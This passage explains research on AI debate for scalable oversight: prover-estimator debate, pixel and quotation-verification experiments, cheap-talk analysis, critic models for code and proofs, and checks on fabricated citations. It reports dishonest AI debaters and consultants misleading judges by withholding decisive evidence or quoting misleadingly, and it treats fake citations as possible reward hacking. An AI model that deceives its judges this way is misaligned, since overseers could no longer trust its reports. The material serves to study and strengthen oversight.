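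Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. A debate that expands only the disputed part, like the one about counting primes, is shorter, but Bob may not be able to find the false step. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so he can't tell which range to challenge. AI researchers call an argument like this an *obfuscated argument*.

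In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob instead gives a probability that each part of the argument is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains the difference between his probability and the truth (1 if the part is true, 0 if it is false) if she is right, and loses it if she is wrong. In the example, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. So Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as Alice can't find it either.

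A dishonest Bob could misuse this rule by spreading a small doubt over many statements. Suppose a conclusion requires ten statements to be true, and all ten are. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for each statement is then off by only 10 percentage points, but his claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false.

The protocol therefore guarantees success for a true argument only if the argument is *ρ-stable*. This means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For the ten statements, ρ is 10. For the earlier list of two thirds of the papers, ρ is about 4, the same as its fractional block sensitivity. If there is a 10% doubt about every paper on the list, the doubt about the majority is at most about 40%. An earlier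 version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem.

A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, but an unstable true argument may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, and suggest leaving mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, to proof-checking software. Their guarantee also covers only average payoffs over many questions, not the verdict on each one. Another limit is that the bound on Bob's computing needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits each claim. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and over a billion for ten.

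### Who decides what is true

Both conditions limit the damage from small errors, but neither protects against a judge who is consistently wrong. In these theorems, the right answer is whatever the procedure M would conclude from the oracle's own answers, so replacing a good judge with a biased one changes the right answer, and the theorems still hold.

Suppose the employer takes "careful" as praise, but referees in this field use it to mean "slow". An applicant has three references that call her careful. If a rival challenges one of them, the employer phones the referee, hears "careful" and counts the reference as good, so the rival loses. The protocol has worked as the theorem guarantees, since the employer would have reached the same decision after phoning all three referees, but in both cases the employer doesn't learn that the applicant is slow.

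Defining the right answer this way is reasonable because it is hard to say what would make a study's methods clearly flawed other than the verdict of careful people who have examined it, and because human verdicts are often the only feedback available for training an AI system on such questions. The definition also separates the question of whether the judge's full procedure would give safe answers from whether a debate can reach the same answers with less work, and the theorems address only the second question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, draws this distinction.

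For the first, the post considers the assumption that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob may then change that fraction of the oracle's answers, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers he changes. It is hard to decide which questions to count, because people may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters may steer almost every debate toward those questions.

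Occasional wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts on their debates in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They constructed problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but a number proportional to k × d if the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause not much more than k mistakes in the long run. Learning from debates is more fragile because the learner sees only verdicts on arguments, never the right answers.

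In a disclosure game, by contrast, the sender's type is a fact that does not depend on what anyone concludes. Economists can therefore count the receiver's errors, including those caused by bias. But they do not model how the receiver recognizes evidence. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on certificates, Escudé explicitly takes no position on whether the limits on a sender's claims come from checks by the receiver or a third party, the sender's concern for her reputation, or disclosure rules.

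This lets the same theorem apply to a court, an auditor or a buyer, but the results are only as reliable as the assumed message sets or pass rates. A receiver who thinks a check passes 5% of false claims, when it really passes 20%, will be 89% sure of a claim that has passed but should be only 67% sure.

One could combine the two approaches by treating the human judge as a fallible test and measuring how often the judge accepts true and false claims. But someone must be able to establish without the judge whether those claims are true. A commenter on the UK institute's post asked how any experiment could measure ε on questions where nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide more accurate answers for comparison. This comparison would miss any bias that the judge and the teams share.

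## Verified pixels and quotations in AI debate experiments

Experiments on AI debate mostly use questions whose answers the researchers already know, so that they can count the judge's mistakes. Many hide a picture or text from the judge to make it weaker than the debaters. The debaters then show the judge selected pieces of the hidden material, and a rule or program guarantees that the pieces are genuine.

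### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues included an experiment of this kind in their original proposal for AI debate. Two programs see an image of a handwritten digit that the judge cannot see. One names the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They can reveal only pixels that contain ink, and they cannot misreport them. The judge is an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random ink pixels. It picks whichever of the two named digits looks more likely from the revealed pixels.

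| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not bound to one digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

This is effectively a disclosure game. The type is the image, and its message set is its ink pixels, so each revealed pixel rules out every image that is blank at that point. Both senders have the same message set and want opposite verdicts. The judge is a naive receiver because it treats the pixels as a random sample even though the debaters chose them.

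The debaters cannot show blank pixels, which makes some lies easier. With six pixels, successful lies mostly involve the digits 8 and 9; the judge often mistakes a 5 for an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues suggest that an honest debater could refute this lie if allowed to show a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

Making the liar name a digit first also makes the honest debater's task much easier. If the liar is not bound to one digit, the judge chooses among all ten, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The honest debater then needs pixels that rule out nine digits. If the image is a 4 and the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that tell a 4 from a 9. The liar's claim is cheap talk, but it helps the honest debater because the liar cannot change it later.

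The first two columns of results both concern a choice among ten digits, so comparing them shows the effect of letting opponents choose the pixels. With six pixels, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, even though the liar chooses three of them. The experiment doesn't show how much the guarantee against false pixels contributes, because the debaters couldn't misreport a pixel in any version.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people in which the debaters could say anything about a photo of a cat or a dog, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice claims that a certain point is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice's claim is true. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning to justify leaving false claims out of their model, arguing that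 a debater gains nothing from a lie that the opponent can point out and the judge can test and punish.

### What a quotation check confirms

Later experiments replaced the image with a story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe how their program checks quotations:

1. The debater marks a passage in its argument as a quotation.
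2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from both the passage and the story.
3. It searches the story for the passage. If it finds an exact match, it labels the quotation as verified, and otherwise as unverified.
4. It leaves everything else in the argument unchecked.

The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations. "Verified" means that the quoted words appear in the story in that order. Suppose the judge must decide whether Mara stole a ring, and the story contains the sentence "'Mara took the ring,' said Tom, who hated her." A debater can quote "Mara took the ring", and the program will verify it. The judge doesn't learn that these are Tom's words, or that Tom finds the ring in his own coat two pages later. Even with the whole sentence, the judge would have to decide whether "took" means "stole". Because the program ignores punctuation, the quotation would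 also pass if Tom had only asked, "Mara took the ring?"

In disclosure-game terms, the story is the type, and its message set contains every string of words in the story. A verified quotation is therefore hard evidence, but it is rarely a witness for an answer about motives or character, because stories that contain the same words can have different answers. Both sides can usually find genuine quotations, so the judge faces the problem of selected evidence described in the section on true messages.

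### Debates about a hidden story

Two experiments from 2022 found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, judges saw arguments with text snippets and could look at the passage for 90 seconds. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added counter-arguments, and judges were still most accurate when they saw no arguments and had little encouragement to abstain.

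In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the passage completely from the judge. The passages were science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, and each question had two possible answers. Most of the human debaters belonged to a university debating team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The human judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single *consultant*, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer and could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater.

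Khan and colleagues used stories from the same collection, with language models as debaters. They ran three rounds and added a baseline in which judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
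| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

For comparison, Khan and colleagues' expert model, which could read the story, was right 92.5% of the time.

The consultants had the same quotation tool as the debaters, so the last two columns show the effect of having an opponent, not of checking quotations. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more than the two debaters together, 402 characters per round against 362. By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. This additional hard evidence did not make up for the missing opponent. Judges made more mistakes with consultants than with debaters, and dishonest human consultants misled them 40% of the time.

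The mistakes fit the theory of selective disclosure. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of such cases. Their consultants quoted passages that made the wrong answer plausible and avoided those that would refute it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not easily tell whether the consultant was hiding it or honestly had none.

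In debates, an opponent can supply the missing passage, but has to find it first. Poor use of evidence by the honest side contributed to 46% of wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues'. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, the correct answer was also hard to show with quotations.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for succeeding where the 2022 experiments had failed: their debates were longer, their judges could not read the story, and their judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, which counts against the last reason. They also found no gain from extra rounds when language models judged. The judges' lack of access to the story is therefore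 the most likely of the three explanations.

### When the judge sees everything

If debate is useful because the text is hidden from the judge, the benefit may come simply from passing on information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could see an article, and a program checked their quotations from it. All judges except the weakest did better with a debate than with neither debate nor article, and better still when they simply read the article.

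In five other tasks, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and there was nothing to quote. The weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the quotation check from that of the hidden article, because each task has both or neither. One set of science questions appeared in both forms, which should make the comparison fairer, but its "article" was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debaters in that version also knew more.

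A verifier in a proof system always runs its test correctly, but a judge in a debate can make mistakes even when a step is checkable. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about simple logical deductions in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

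### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of checkable messages. They kept the stories hidden from the judge model and compared debates in which the debaters could give only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same when a single consultant replaced the debaters.

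The first difference suggests that hard evidence helps, and the second that free text helps the liar. However, removing quotations removes both the story's words and the assurance that they are genuine. A version that kept the quotations but hid the labels would separate these two effects. The comparison also used only one model as judge, and people may respond differently. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Some language models, by contrast, accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

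Kenton and colleagues interpret the result as showing that most of the judge's accuracy comes from the check rather than the argument. They doubt that people supervising very capable AI systems would have such a tool. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They note that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

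### Is competitive debate cheap talk?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that a debate is a form of cheap talk when each debater's payoff depends only on the verdict. Such a game always has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and a rational judge learns nothing from them. In the worst case, therefore, the judge is as likely to err with a debate as without one. Chen, Niu and colleagues say this is compatible with the gains in the quotation experiments, because those debates may have reached a more informative equilibrium.

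Their model implies a stronger conclusion than they draw. Suppose both debaters have seen a hidden coin, and Alice wants the judge to say heads while Bob wants tails. Each can say the same things whether the coin shows heads or tails, and their payoffs for each verdict are also the same, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so the judge says heads equally often whichever side the coin shows, and no equilibrium makes the verdict more accurate.

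This argument does not apply to the quotation experiments, because a debater can send a verified quotation only if the story contains it. The messages available to Alice and Bob therefore depend on the truth, so the two games differ. This explains the gains better than a lucky choice of equilibrium would. The cheap-talk account applies more directly to Khan and colleagues' arguments-only version, where accuracy fell as the account predicts.

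The argument also assumes a judge with unlimited computing power. Any sender can name 83 as a factor, whether or not it is one, so economists would call the message cheap talk. The message still helps a judge who has no time to search for the factors of 8,051. A debate about code or mathematics can help in the same way, even if the judge sees the whole problem.

In practice, debates can also leave a judge worse off, which should not happen to a rational judge who is free to ignore them. Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of language models look for mistakes in other models' answers and scored the results with F2, a 0-to-100 measure that gives extra weight to finding every mistake. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model alone. The debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims.

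Their alternative asks the debaters to work together and supply whatever evidence the other has missed. It also checks quotations by exact matching, asks debaters to look for errors in their own claims, and has them state how confident they are. It was the only kind of debate they tested that did better on average than the stronger model alone, but the overall gain doesn't show how much each change contributes.

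*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the advantage of cooperation depends on the judge. With one pair of models, the weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher under a cooperative format than under debate, but two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. The stronger judges may have been better at learning from the conflict.

### Critics of code and proofs

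In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without hiding anything. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the same problem, an answer and the proposer's arguments, but no critic.

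They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The scale runs from 0 to 100.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

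The last two changes are not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues found that in the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections as if they were testimony. The rate at which these judges did their own checking also fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken.

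The experiment can't show which difference matters, because it had only five pairs and the two differences occurred together. The first three pairs were also the most capable overall. Still, the results suggest that making a message checkable is not enough if the judge responds by checking less.

A critic can refute a wrong program with a single input on which it fails, but no single input proves a program right. This fits the finding that critics mainly reduced false acceptances. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first statement added no measurable benefit.

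*VeRA* (2026) reports a larger improvement on mathematical problems. It tested 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, running each system three times. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted about 25 wrong answers per run, while a debate system accepted three. The proportion of accepted answers that were correct rose from 55.1% to 92.5%. The debate system also rejected fewer correct answers, 21 instead of about 28. Some of those it rejected had solutions that were hard to check, and the models had raised mistaken objections to others. But the debate system could call a model up to 25 times for each answer, while the single judge used one call. The result doesn't show how much a single judge would have gained from 25 attempts.

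### Counting only the checks that the judge performs

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) let a person ask a language model for explanations to decide what to check next, but only checks that the person carries out count towards accepting a claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed. Each application has to supply upper limits on how often a false claim passes a check and on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. If both limits are right, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model outputs.

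Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements. Checking one requirement at random finds the problem with probability 1/20. The organizer would need 59 independent random checks to find it at least 95% of the time, so checking all 20 once would be easier. Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. If the organizer mistakenly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a schedule with no conflicts passes 20 checks 82% of the time, but 59 checks only 55% of the time.

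Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested this with people, only in simulations where one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend.

### Citations to outside sources

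In a debate about the real world, a program cannot check quotations against a single story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims with help from either two debaters or one consultant. The models in both formats had reference sources and cited them, so this comparison again tests the effect of having an opponent, not of citing sources.

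In *Debating Truth* (2025), a GPT-4o model reasoning on its own classified 81.6% of claims correctly when given evidence that human annotators had selected, but only 63.8% when given evidence from a search. Debate did better than the alternatives with both kinds of evidence. The experiment did not vary whether the judge could check what the debaters said, so it doesn't show whether such checks mattered.

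Confirming that a source exists is also harder than matching a string in a story. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic check to look up works that language models had cited. On a hand-labelled sample, the check matched the human labels only 46% of the time. It could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. A second model with web search therefore reviewed the 31,980 citations that the check had marked as fabricated or unverifiable, but not those it had accepted as real. Trusting the accepted citations without review had worked on earlier data but failed on the new ones.
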